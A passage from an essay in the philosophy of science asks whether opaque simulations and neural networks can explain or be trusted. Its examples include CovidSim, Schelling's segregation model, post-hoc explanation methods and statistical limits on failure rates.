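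The team also compared the spread of the inputs with the spread of the predictions, measuring each as the standard deviation divided by the mean. The inputs had an average spread of about 20%, while the predicted deaths had a spread of 61% in the stricter scenario and 39% in the other. The program therefore roughly tripled the uncertainty in the first scenario and doubled it in the second. Three inputs accounted for half of the variation in predicted deaths in the stricter scenario and two-thirds in the other: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before cases were isolated.

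Neither scenario's range of predictions fitted Britain's recorded deaths well. But Imperial's report did not claim to forecast the death toll, and its main message was that the government would have to combine several measures. The poor fit also can't show whether CovidSim's structure was at fault, because the team did not change it and held R₀ and the intensive-care thresholds fixed within each scenario.

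Imperial had originally kept the code closed. The team managed to run that closed version too, and reproduced the report's results exactly on a cloud service but not on a Linux machine. They did most of their work on the later public release, which let them list the inputs and run the program thousands of times on a supercomputer in Poznań. Ken Rice and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh also used the release, and found in 2020 that CovidSim would have forecast the first wave well with an R₀ of about 3.5. They also found that, in the model, adding school closures to other measures could increase total deaths by postponing infections to a later wave.

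The 2021 team's method, however, only required setting the program's inputs and recording its outputs, so nobody had to read the code. Imperial could have allowed the same study through a website without releasing the code, as long as it published a list of the inputs and what they meant. But anyone who wanted to add a missing process, or change how the simulated people meet, would have needed the code or a rebuilt version of the program.

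### What removes segregation from Schelling's chessboard

Schelling's model is small enough for anyone to change its structure. In the version that Kuorikoski and Ylikoski describe, it has these rules:

1. Agents from two groups occupy the squares of a board, one to a square, and some squares stay empty.
2. An agent is satisfied if its own group makes up at least a certain share of its neighbors, such as a third.
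3. A dissatisfied agent moves to a randomly chosen empty square.
4. The moves continue until every agent is satisfied.

None of these agents wants segregation. If the two groups alternate like the colors of a chessboard, an agent in the middle has eight neighbors, four of them from its own group, and stays. If members of the other group replace two of those four, only a quarter of its neighbors are from its own group, so it moves. Its departure leaves nearby members of its group with one fewer neighbor of their own kind, and its arrival elsewhere may put a member of the other group below a third. A few moves can therefore trigger many more and leave the board highly segregated. In the version supplied with the modeling program NetLogo, agents who want 30% of their neighbors to be like them end up with about 70% on average.

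Hardly anyone would foresee the result from these rules, even though everyone can read them. Researchers have spent decades changing the model to find out what the result depends on. According to Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, segregation survives most changes to the size of the neighborhood, the strength of the preferences and the number of empty homes. It may disappear if researchers change how neighborhoods are laid out, how often agents make random mistakes, or what form their preferences take. In 2006, for example, Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare reported much less segregation when agents responded gradually to every change in their neighborhood instead of reacting only at a threshold. Other sociologists disputed their analysis in 2009. The speed of the process and the pattern of segregation vary far more from version to version than whether segregation occurs.

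The model leaves out most of the familiar causes of segregation in real cities, including income differences, lenders who refuse mortgages in minority neighborhoods, and estate agents who steer families toward certain areas. Even so, it shows that a segregated city is not proof that its residents want segregation. It also gives a reason to doubt that ending discrimination would be enough to integrate a city. Both are claims about what is possible. The model can't establish how much of Chicago's segregation comes from mild preferences, and Kuorikoski and Ylikoski describe using it to explain a particular city as a bet that the model's mechanism plays a central role there.

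The versions without segregation help researchers decide what to look for in Chicago. If gradual responses can remove segregation, researchers need to find out whether residents there respond gradually or at a threshold, a question that running only the original rules would not have raised.

### When different models agree

Robustness analysis means changing a model's assumptions to see whether a result still holds. The biologist Richard Levins, who made the idea well known in 1966, recommended studying one problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If all the models gave the same result, that result was unlikely to depend on any one simplification.

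In 2006, Michael Weisberg set out a procedure for finding what models' results depend on. Modelers first check whether a varied group of models gives the same result. Then they look for a shared structure that produces it. They next propose that if a real system has this structure and nothing interferes, the result will occur. Finally, they test how much the models can change before this conditional fails. For Schelling's model, the conditional might be that a city becomes segregated if its residents move freely and leave whenever their group is too small a share of their neighbors.

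In 1993, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that agreement among models is not evidence about the world. If we know one of the models is true, whatever they all predict must be true. But Levins said his models were all false, and false models can all make the same false prediction. They may agree only because they share an assumption.

The epidemic equation illustrates Orzack and Sober's point. Its derivation doesn't use how long people are ill or how soon they become infectious. A hundred models could differ on both and still predict that an R₀ of 2 leads to 80% of the population being infected, provided they all assumed random mixing and lasting immunity. Because they share the assumption of random mixing, they would all be wrong about the population whose halves never meet.

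Levins replied in the same year that the models in a robustness analysis share a core that scientists have other reasons to believe, and that agreement among the models shows the result comes from this core. Weisberg similarly argues that agreement supports the claim that a system with the shared structure will show the result, but that scientists have to observe a particular system to find out whether it has the structure. In 2010, Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni defended robustness analysis in economics as a way to check that a result doesn't depend on assumptions that modelers make only to keep the mathematics manageable. Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova answered in 2011 that economists can rarely vary all of these assumptions, so some false ones usually remain untested.

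Orzack and Sober are right about agreement taken alone, and their critics largely concede it, but the replies show that robustness analysis is still useful. The first premise of the argument from opacity is that the user must know which parts of the model produce the result, and robustness analysis is one of the best ways to find out. It helps less with the second premise, that the user needs grounds for a key. Fragility is a reason not to apply a result to a real city, and showing that the result is robust removes that reason, but someone still has to study the city.

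### Parts that cannot be changed one at a time

Modifying a model to see what its results depend on assumes that a researcher can change one part and leave the rest as it was. Woodward calls a system modular if interventions can do this. Schelling's model is modular, since a researcher can replace the rule about preferences without changing the rule about where agents move. Climate models with decades of accumulated fixes are only partly modular, because a change to one part can interfere with a fix in another. Careful work can sometimes separate the effects.

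Trained neural networks are harder to study this way. Anyone who has the weights can change them, but a single weight usually doesn't stand for anything in the target, so changing it doesn't answer a question about the target. A researcher can change the training data and retrain the network. But the random starting weights also affect what a network learns, so she would have to retrain it several times to tell the effect of the data from chance. She can also change the inputs, as the 2021 team did with CovidSim. She can learn from this how the output depends on the inputs, but not which parts of the network are responsible.

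Premise 3 of the argument about explanation requires that people other than the makers be able to inspect, rebuild and change a model. Of these, being able to change the model matters most for explanation. Inspection shows what there is to change, and rebuilding is a slow way to get a version one can change, so anyone who can already change the original doesn't need to rebuild it to find out what its results depend on. A more defensible premise would require only that someone be able to change the parts that matter, one at a time, and see or work out what follows.

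That somebody could be the model's maker, such as the physicist who never shows anyone her notes. Outsiders may ask questions she overlooked and are less likely to share her illusions about what she understands, but she can have an explanation without them. But the revised premise is harder to satisfy in one respect, because being allowed to change a model, as anyone is when a network's weights are public, is no longer enough.

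A user can come to trust a program without changing any of its parts, by comparing its outputs with observations, as the person who timed the pendulums did.

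## Whether an opaque model can explain its target

Anyone can test a trained neural network against observations, and some networks predict better than any rival method. But according to Premise 1 of the argument about explanation, a model can explain something only if its user knows which parts of the model produce its result. Nobody knows this about most large networks, so if the premise is true, those networks can't explain anything, however well they predict.

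Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to its target, is mainly what stops scientists from understanding a phenomenon with a neural network, rather than the model's opacity. She therefore relaxes premise 1 but keeps premise 2, which requires grounds for a key.

### Three equally opaque networks

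Scientists often explain things without knowing how every part of their tools works. Suppose a climate program calculates factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. A programmer can write this as a loop or as a function that calls itself, and a climate scientist can explain the program's results without knowing which. Sullivan calls such hidden details implementation black boxes. Schelling's segregation model has them too, since a researcher learns the same thing from coins on a board as from any computer version.

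She does think a model can be too opaque to explain its target. If people knew only that a box turns a mixed board into a segregated one, they couldn't use it to explain segregation by preferences, because they wouldn't know that preferences were involved. But she thinks neural networks are less opaque than that. Their makers choose the architecture, understand the training procedure and test the result on new data, and they can find out indirectly which inputs matter most.

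Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers about equally opaque. The first, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. Researchers at Mount Sinai trained it on the records of more than 700,000 patients and tested it on 76,214 of them for 78 conditions, and it improved predictive accuracy by 15%. But it did badly on diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. The researchers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine checkups, so how often a patient had been tested revealed little. The network was apparently tracking doctors' decisions to order tests as well as the diseases. Sullivan concludes that the network's link to the causes of disease is uncertain.

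The second network classifies moles in photographs as healthy or as melanomas, and its makers reported in 2017 that it outperformed dermatologists. Here the link is strong because doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. Sullivan thinks the network can help them understand and explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy, at least on white skin, which most of the training images showed.

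The third is a network meant to identify people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures of each of two people, one of whom identified as gay, it picked out that person 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its makers presented this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But many of the features it tracked were cultural, such as grooming and the conventions of dating-profile pictures, which are not evidence about prenatal hormones. Sullivan finds the link so weak that the network can't help us understand where sexual orientation comes from.

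The three networks are equally opaque but provide different amounts of understanding, so something other than opacity must account for the difference. This is a good argument that links matter, but not that opacity is irrelevant. A gardener who gives three plants the same amount of water and sees them grow to different heights learns that something besides water affects growth, but not that plants can do without water. The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart raised this objection in their reply to Sullivan.

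The melanoma case also supports her view less than it seems to. Color and shape are signs of melanoma and don't cause it, just as a falling barometer is a sign of a storm. The network may help a doctor explain a recommendation for a biopsy, but it doesn't explain why the patient has cancer.

### How much must a user know about the network?

Räz and Beisbart argue that a neural network differs from a program that computes factorials by a hidden method. A user of the factorial program still knows exactly what it computes and can state the rule in one line. Nobody can state such a rule for a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Even if every image is a grid of 28 by 28 black or white pixels, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶. People know the right answer for the 70,000 labeled images in the standard collection, but they have no short rule for classifying the rest and no short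 description of what the network does with them.

They also doubt that the available tools fill this gap. Sullivan relies partly on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the network's output. Each map covers one image and shows only the effect of small changes to it, so a map for one mole may be of little use for understanding the next. Computer scientists also reported in 2018 that some popular methods of making these maps failed a basic test of whether the map changes when someone scrambles the network or its training data.

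A further objection concerns why networks succeed on new data. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues took standard collections of labeled images and shuffled the labels at random, which removed any real relationship between image and label. The networks still fitted the labels, which they could do only by memorizing them. Yet the same kinds of network, trained on the correct labels, do well on new images. Researchers have made progress in explaining this, but there was no complete explanation when Räz and Beisbart wrote. Without one, according to Räz and Beisbart, a user can't rule out that a particular network succeeds by exploiting a coincidence in the data, in which case it doesn't explain the phenomenon.

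Sullivan could reply that relying on a coincidence is a problem with the link. Räz and Beisbart answer that people have to understand the network better to find out which features it uses, because that is a fact about the network. They conclude that opacity and link uncertainty aren't separate.

The network trained on dating photographs supports them. Sullivan reports in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that the network's makers used saliency maps and found that it relied heavily on makeup and hairstyle. Making the network a little less opaque showed them that the link between it and its target was weak.

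In that paper she also argues that how transparent a model needs to be depends on the consequences of wrongly accepting it. A mistaken theory about faces and sexual orientation could encourage discrimination, and theories that read character from faces have long been used to justify racism. So scientists should demand more outside evidence for such a model and check more carefully that they have correctly identified what it relies on. A network that reads handwritten numbers needs much less of both. This is sensible advice about when to accept an explanation, but it has less bearing on whether the explanation is correct, since a false account of what causes something is still false when little depends on it.

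Much of the disagreement is about what counts as understanding. Sullivan mainly claims that networks such as Deep Patient provide how-possibly explanations. Räz and Beisbart agree that networks can suggest hypotheses and reveal connections among the things they cover, but deny that an opaque network gives anything close to a how-actually explanation. They also point out that one of Sullivan's examples, how it is possible to predict many diseases with one model, is a question about prediction, not disease. They are right about that, and few critics of opaque models would dispute the weaker claim that is left.

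### Representing without resembling

A network may also seem too unlike its target to represent it. The melanoma network does arithmetic on images shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, and nothing in a patient's skin corresponds to that arithmetic. Sullivan answers in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that a model can be useful without resembling its target if an interpretative function, which is another name for the translation key, connects the two. She borrows Nguyen's example of a photograph of Barack Obama with the colors inverted. It looks less like him than an ordinary photograph does, but a viewer who knows to invert the colors back can draw the same conclusions from it.

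For the melanoma network, the function would need two steps. First, some method has to turn the network's weights into features that people can recognize, such as differences in pigmentation. Then a rule has to turn those features into a claim about moles. This claim should be more cautious than the network's output. For example, if the network classified one image as melanoma because of its pigmentation, a doctor might conclude that such pigmentation can be a sign of melanoma.

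Sullivan admits that nobody may know the right function for a given network, and that this may be where opacity becomes a problem. This concedes more than it seems to, because the first step is to make the network less opaque. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) is more skeptical, arguing that ordinary work with neural networks lacks the interpretive activities that scientists usually use to make a model represent something.

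Florian Boge has a similar worry. In the equation for a mass bouncing on a spring, one symbol stands for the mass's position, another for friction and another for the frequency of the bounces. If the equation predicts the motion, a physicist can use these meanings to explain why the mass slows down. A network can predict well even if its weights don't stand for anything, and usually nobody checks whether they do. Boge concludes that a network on its own has too little content to explain the mechanism behind its data. Scientists can still use it to learn about the mechanism, but they have to decide what the inputs and outputs mean, work out what the trained network represents, and connect that to the mechanism using knowledge they already have. He considers this compatible with Sullivan's view.

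In 2014, Pierre Baldi and colleagues trained networks to separate simulated particle collisions that produced a new particle from ordinary ones. Other methods did much better when physicists supplied useful combinations of the measurements, such as a reconstructed mass. The deep network did nearly as well without these combinations as with them, which suggests that it had constructed something equivalent from the simpler measurements. Boge and de Regt, in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, likewise see some evidence that networks might acquire complex physical concepts.

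A 2018 study tested which quantities a network was using. The physicists removed the information about one quantity from the data and checked whether the network could still tell the two kinds of collision apart. For one hypothetical particle, the network did no better than chance once they removed the mass. For another, they also had to remove a quantity related to the angles at which particles flew off.

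But these physicists were using simulated data, and they already knew which quantities to try. Boge is concerned about real discoveries. If a network picked out a group of collisions that no theory had predicted, physicists might have no concept for what those collisions had in common, and so be unable to explain what they had discovered.

### The gap between two checks

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that even if a network predicted perfectly and scientists had a completely accurate description of how it did so, they would still not be entitled to claim that the phenomenon works the way the network does.

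Their argument concerns post-hoc explanation methods, which people apply to a network after training to describe what it relies on. Saliency maps are one kind. Another, SHAP, takes the difference between the network's output for one case and its average output, and divides it among the inputs. Counterfactual methods look for a small change to the inputs that would change the output. Scientists in fields from neuroscience to economics now use these methods to try to learn about brains and economies, not just about their networks.

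Oh and Jin describe the process as a chain with three items:

- f is the phenomenon, treated as a function that takes conditions as inputs and gives outcomes.
- h* is the trained network, which approximates f.
- g* is the explanation, which describes h*.

Scientists can check whether h* is reliable by comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and whether g* is faithful by comparing it with h*. If h* is reliable, they have reason to believe its predictions, and if g* is faithful, they have a correct description of the network. But they want a claim about the structure of f, meaning its causes or mechanism, and neither check examines that. Making the checks stricter won't help, because the first uses only the phenomenon's outcomes and the second doesn't use the phenomenon at all.

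An example from medicine shows the problem in its mildest form. In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues studied neural networks trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out data from the same sources as their training data, but lost about half their performance at new hospitals. Saliency maps showed that they relied partly on the markers technicians place on X-rays to show left and right. The team confirmed this by swapping markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so the markers correlated with the diagnosis.

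The maps were faithful throughout. They highlighted markers in the same way as cloudy patches in the lungs, and people could tell which was the mistake only because they already knew something about X-rays and lungs. Testing at other hospitals also exposed the problem, but it would not have if the coincidence had held at every hospital.

### The heater and the fan

A small calculation shows what happens when it does hold everywhere. Suppose a greenhouse has one switch that turns on both a heater and a fan. Seeds sprout in a tray if the heater is on, and the fan makes no difference. A grower records 1,000 trays, half with the switch on and half with it off, and trains the simplest possible network on the records:

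output = a × heater + b × fan

Each input is 1 if the device is on and 0 if it is off. The network predicts sprouting if the output is above 0.5. Training has to find values for the weights a and b.

The two inputs are always equal in the data, so the error has the same slope with respect to both weights, and each round of training changes them by the same amount. Training stops changing them once they add up to 1. If they started at −0.5 and 0.5, both rise by 0.5 and end at 0 and 1, so the network uses only the fan. If they started at 0.5 and −0.5, it uses only the heater. The data don't favor either result, so the random starting weights determine which one occurs.

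The last two rows of the table show what happens if the grower gets the network that uses the fan and unplugs one device at a time.

| Trays | Heater | Fan | Do seeds sprout? | Network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 recorded, switch on | On | On | Yes | Yes |
| 500 recorded, switch off | Off | Off | No | No |
| Experiment: fan unplugged | On | Off | Yes | No |
| Experiment: heater unplugged | Off | On | No | Yes |

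The network is right about all 1,000 recorded trays. An explanation that attributes its predictions entirely to the fan is perfectly faithful to the network. But the grower would be wrong to conclude that the fan makes seeds sprout, because they still sprout when it is unplugged.

Recording another million trays wouldn't help as long as the switch controls both devices. A network that used the heater would make the same predictions for every tray, so no test on those trays could distinguish the two networks. A large network could make the same mistake, but the grower would need a post-hoc method to discover that it used the fan.

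If she had gotten the other network, she would have concluded, correctly, that the heater makes seeds sprout. Oh and Jin argue that she still wouldn't have known it. Her evidence, a perfect record and a faithful explanation, would have been just as good if the network had used the fan, so she would have been right by luck.

They extend the argument to a model that agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input, including the cases in the last two rows. Such a model might still work by a different mechanism, because many mechanisms can produce the same behavior. This is less of a problem on a what-if account of explanation. If the grower knew that her network was right about what happens when each device runs alone, she would know what sprouting depends on, even if she knew nothing about the biology of seeds. But she could find out that the network was right only by unplugging something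 in the greenhouse.

### From a candidate to an explanation

A faithful explanation of a reliable network can still suggest a hypothesis, or a how-possibly explanation, for scientists to investigate, and Oh and Jin don't conclude that these methods are useless. Motesharei (2026), in *Exploration Before Representation*, argues that scientists often use machine-learning models mainly for exploration and leave the question of how the models represent a target for later. Used this way, the greenhouse network has helped the grower by drawing her attention to the fan, which she can test in an afternoon.

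Even a hypothesis needs support from outside the chain. A network can rely on anything that helps it predict, including a hospital's left and right markers, and nobody would propose that the markers cause disease. According to Oh and Jin, a feature is worth considering as a hypothesis only when it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from systems that scientists already understand, or can be tested.

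To turn the candidate into a how-actually explanation, scientists need evidence that would differ if the candidate were false. The grower's best option is to unplug the fan. If she couldn't, she might look for a greenhouse with separate switches, or consult botanists who have studied how temperature affects seeds. For Deep Patient, Sullivan suggests clinical trials, studies that follow patients for many years, and further statistical models. The models would be the weakest evidence, because models trained on similar records could all share the same coincidence.

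The grower could try to avoid the problem by building the right structure into the network. If she removed the connection from the fan to the output, only the heater could affect the prediction, and a faithful explanation would correctly identify the heater. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* similarly proposes that a network can represent its target when theory has guided the design of its architecture. Oh and Jin accept that this can work, but point out that the claim about the heater would come from the grower, not the network. The network also wouldn't show how warmth makes a seed sprout, because her design doesn't cover that.

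This supports premise 2, since the grower has no explanation without outside grounds for the key. But it weakens premise 3, that nobody can have such grounds unless people other than the makers can inspect, rebuild and change the model. Botanists can study seeds without ever seeing the grower's network.

### A network that stands in for a simulation

Cosmologists use neural networks in one area where most of the outside support is already in place. To find out why matter in the universe is spread out as it is, with galaxies gathered in clusters, they run simulations that start with matter spread almost evenly and calculate how gravity pulls it together. These are called N-body simulations because they represent matter as many particles, more than 16 million in one project. Each particle stands for a region containing a vast number of real ones.

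The result depends on several numbers, the cosmological parameters, which astronomers can't usually measure directly. Cosmologists instead simulate many combinations of values and look for those whose results match the observed distribution of matter. Each simulation takes a lot of computing, and a full search needs far more simulations than anyone can run.

*Can Machine Learning Provide Understanding?* (Meskhidze 2021) describes a program cosmologists use called an emulator. They run a limited number of simulations, train a neural network or another statistical method on the results, and use it to estimate what the simulation would have given for other parameter values. The emulator contains no laws of physics. One team called theirs an "infinitely fast black-box oracle".

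Meskhidze argues that an emulator can nevertheless provide whatever understanding the simulations provide. Cosmologists already have a theory of how matter clusters, so they use the emulator only to explore how the simulation's results depend on the parameters. For that purpose, they can ignore how it arrives at its estimates. If they doubt an estimate, they can run the simulation with the same parameter values and compare.

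She is right about questions of that kind. If cosmologists ask why the universe has this distribution of matter rather than a slightly different one, part of the answer is the values of the parameters, and an accurate emulator helps them find those values. If they ask why matter forms clusters at all, the answer is that gravity makes small differences in density grow. That answer is in the simulation and the theory behind it. Someone who had only the emulator and had never heard of gravity could predict the effect of changing a parameter but couldn't explain the clusters.

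The case shows that premise 1 is too strict. The cosmologists don't know which parts of the emulator produce its estimates, yet they can use it in an explanation because they know which parts of the simulation produce the results it imitates. The premise would be easier to defend if it required the user to know what the result depends on, whether from the model or from another source.

Deep Patient has no equation-based simulation of schizophrenia to speed up, so doctors who want to explain the disease have to find out what the network relies on and then test whether that matters in patients.

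### Transparent models have the same gap

Oh and Jin write about opaque models, but their argument also applies to transparent ones. They grant that the explanation may be perfectly faithful, and a user with a perfect description of a model is in the same position as a user whose model was transparent from the start. The greenhouse network is transparent. Anyone can read its two weights, change them or retrain the network in seconds. The grower could do all of this and still believe that the fan makes seeds sprout.

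A model can be transparent without explaining its target. The rules of Schelling's segregation model were public from the start and simple enough to carry out by hand. But according to Sullivan, the model couldn't explain segregation in actual cities when Schelling introduced it, because no evidence connected people's preferences to where they moved. The geographer William Clark tested that connection in the early 1990s and found limited support for it, but his work didn't make the model any more transparent.

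Transparency can still make it much easier to find out that a link is missing. *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan, 2022) describes researchers who wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. A neural network was the most accurate. A simpler model, trained on the same data, consisted of rules that people could read, and one rule associated asthma with a very low risk of death. The pattern was real, but only because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that sent them home because of the rule would have put them in danger.

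The readable model was as wrong about the effect of asthma as an opaque model could have been. But doctors could see its rule, and they knew enough about asthma to realize that something other than the disease must be keeping these patients alive. The researchers inferred that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and they decided not to use the network.

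## Whether an opaque model's results can be trusted on their record

A hospital can use a network's predictions about pneumonia without being able to explain pneumonia, but it needs good reason to believe the predictions. The rule about asthma removed that reason. People trust many devices this way. A nurse relies on a thermometer without knowing why its reading follows a patient's temperature, because such thermometers are usually right and somebody has calibrated this one.

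Computational reliabilists hold that an opaque program's results can deserve trust for the same kind of reason. They therefore reject the third premise of the argument about trust, that outsiders must be able to inspect, rebuild and change the program.

### Trust without a view inside

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, start from the skeptical worry that nobody could justifiably believe the results of most simulations if doing so required checking every step behind them. They respond by adapting process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. For example, someone with good eyesight can know there is a tree ahead without knowing anything about retinas.

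Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: verification and validation, robustness analysis, the past successes and failures of the methods it uses, and expert knowledge. These sources must be reliable too, so trust in a simulation depends on trust in the validation methods, which in turn depends on something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Durán and Formanek don't say where this chain ends. That is true, but the same problem applies to thermometers, which nurses still have good reason to use.

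Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the view to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator":

- Technical performance includes accuracy on test data, the handling of errors, and how the makers chose their data and settings.
- Scientific practice covers how well the system builds in established theories, concepts and expert knowledge.
- Social assessment is what other scientists conclude after debating the outputs and trying to replicate them.

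His main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical papers and data. In 2020, researchers used it to look for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19, and it picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. The system used a search method with a good track record and a map of known relationships among diseases, genes and drugs. Other scientists then warned that baricitinib could leave some patients more vulnerable to other viruses. The researchers largely accepted the warning, and further laboratory tests supported their view of the drug.

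Durán contrasts this with a network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, built in 2016 to recognize criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 ID photos, about 1,120 of them of people with no convictions. Given one photo from each group, the network picked out the criminal about 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so they concluded that it had not simply overfitted its data. Durán still considers it unreliable, because its two categories have no connection to what scientists know about crime. Whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, which nobody can infer from a face.

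Durán is right not to trust the network, but his definition of reliability doesn't by itself justify distrusting it. He calls a system reliable if its outputs are true most of the time, and a system could meet that standard without any theory, as a dog trained to sniff out explosives does. The missing theory matters because without one we have no reason to expect the same score on other photographs. Durán himself wonders whether the network would do as well on a larger and more varied set.

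This fits his view that reliability is a propensity and not just a track record. A reliable method would usually succeed across an appropriate range of cases, including untried ones. Its record is evidence of how it would perform across that range, and statistics can be used to measure how strong that evidence is.

### What 300 successes support

Suppose testers run a program on n cases, chosen independently and at random from the kind it will be used on. If the program fails on a share p of such cases, the chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. A program that fails 1% of the time would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of passing 300 tests in a row. So if a program passes all 300, either its failure rate is below about 1% or the testers saw something that had less than a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians say that the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. When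 a program passes every test, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a good estimate of this upper limit on its failure rate.

| Tests, with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

One failure in 300 tests would raise the upper limit on the program's failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Even if the program passed all 300 tests, a hospital that used it on 10,000 patients could not rule out nearly 100 mistakes.

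The calculation also requires independent tests. Suppose the 300 cases are ten X-rays from each of 30 patients, and the program gets either all of a patient's X-rays right or none of them. The testers have then in effect run only 30 tests, and the limit is 9.5%.

The tests must also resemble the cases the program will handle in use. If 5% of those cases are of a kind the testers never tried, the program could fail on all of them, whatever its record. Its overall failure rate could then be as high as about 6%, even if it fails on only 1% of familiar cases. A record can also stop being a reliable guide when conditions change, as happened with Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated flu cases from web searches.

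IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, shows that a good record in one country may not hold in another. Durán describes it as successful in the United States, although journalists reported that IBM had exaggerated many of its claims. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. This disagreement shows that a hospital in Seoul could not rely on the American record, though it doesn't prove that the program was wrong.

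A program with a low average failure rate can also fail every time in a particular case. For example, a program might work on every day except February 29. Testers who choose 300 days at random from a four-year cycle have an 81% chance of missing that day. They would correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 1% (it is about 0.07%), but the program would still give a wrong answer every February 29.

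Symons and Horner think this kind of branching undermines the use of ordinary statistics for software. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that sampling can't describe how errors are spread through a program. They overstate the problem in one respect, because if testers choose cases at random from those the program will be given, the limits in the table hold however the errors are spread through the code.

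But Symons and Horner are right that a program's successes are weak evidence about nearby cases. A bathroom scale that is accurate at 60 and 80 kilograms will almost certainly be close at 70, but a program can be right at 60 and 80 and badly wrong at 70, because an "if" statement can make it run faulty code for that one value.

Rare errors matter most when they do great harm. Durán discusses the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software errors gave patients overdoses. He blames poor testing, cryptic error messages, badly trained operators and the lack of a backup to protect patients when the software failed. Ramón Alvarado concludes more generally that nobody can judge a device's reliability without knowing what kinds of errors it makes and where they come from. This requirement seems too strict for a program that sorts galaxies, but it is sensible for one that controls a radiation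 beam. Even there, a separate device that cuts off the beam at a safe dose could protect patients from errors that nobody understands.

### When there is little to test against

Scientists often use simulations because they have few observations, so for many simulations nobody can build up a record like this. Testing the sea-level projections of the climate model HadCM3 over 300 separate centuries would take 30,000 years. Scientists can compare the model with the past century, but that is one case, and the modelers already knew how it turned out.

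Modelers can test parts of a simulation against experiments, for example by comparing its treatment of cloud droplets with laboratory measurements. The philosopher Wendy Parker also recommends asking how likely a simulation would be to give its result if the hypothesis in question were false. If a climate model matches the last century's temperatures equally well whether its clouds warm or cool the planet, even a close match is no evidence about which effect clouds have. Parker complains that much evaluation of simulations does little more than compare their output side by side with observations.

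Without a long record, reliabilists have to depend more on their other indicators, and many of these, such as verification and robustness analysis, require somebody to look inside the model or change it. Durán's list of technical indicators includes how programmers dealt with kludges, which nobody can learn from the output. So under reliabilism a user doesn't have to trace the computation, but somebody else still has to inspect the model extensively.

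The third premise is false for a model with a long and relevant record. People who have run 300 fair tests against the target have grounds to rely on the next result, even if they have not seen the code. These tests compare finished claims with the target, so they check the computation and the translation key together. The premise is much more plausible for a projection that nobody can test, although the people who inspect and change the model could be its makers.

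### Relying on a computation as on testimony

Users who can neither test a simulation nor look inside it have to rely on what others tell them about it, and some philosophers think this is reasonable. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued that people are entitled to rely on their senses, and on what others tell them, without first collecting evidence that these are trustworthy. People would know very little without this entitlement, but a reason for doubt can remove it.

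Burge applied the idea to mathematical proofs that rely on computers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms extended it to simulations in 2014, as did Beisbart in 2017. Barberousse and Vorms think a simulation's results inherit support from the experts who built it, the methods it uses and the mathematics behind them. Beisbart argues that it is reasonable to trust simulations on the assumption that they work, because they are so opaque and are the work of so many experts.

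John Symons and Alvarado objected in 2019 that Burge's argument about proofs assumes the computer passes on the mathematics without adding anything that needs a different kind of support. But simulations contain approximations and adjusted numbers, and only experience can show whether these are any good. They also argued that trust in a method doesn't carry over to a device that uses it. People who trust arithmetic still want evidence that a particular bookkeeper adds correctly. And a complex simulation usually has new parts, or old parts in a new combination, which is itself a reason for doubt.

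Other philosophers base trust in a model's results on the skill of its modelers. Symons and Alvarado reply that a theory of trust should explain how a scientist who believes a simulation differs from someone who believes an oracle, and that trusting skilled people also requires evidence.

These objections are convincing for new simulations. In the rainfall program, addition is sound and the programmer may have been competent, but the total was still 98% too low. Users are more plausibly entitled to trust an old and heavily used program, but they also have its record, which is a better reason to trust it. Still, entitlement describes how scientists treat most of their tools, since hardly any climate scientist checks the compiler. It is a reasonable starting point as long as mistakes would come to light and users could withdraw their trust, but a mistaken projection for 2100 might not come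 to light for decades.

### Images of black holes

Astronomers who photograph black holes have few observations and can't experiment on what they study. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) argues that these astronomers can still use opaque methods safely under certain conditions.

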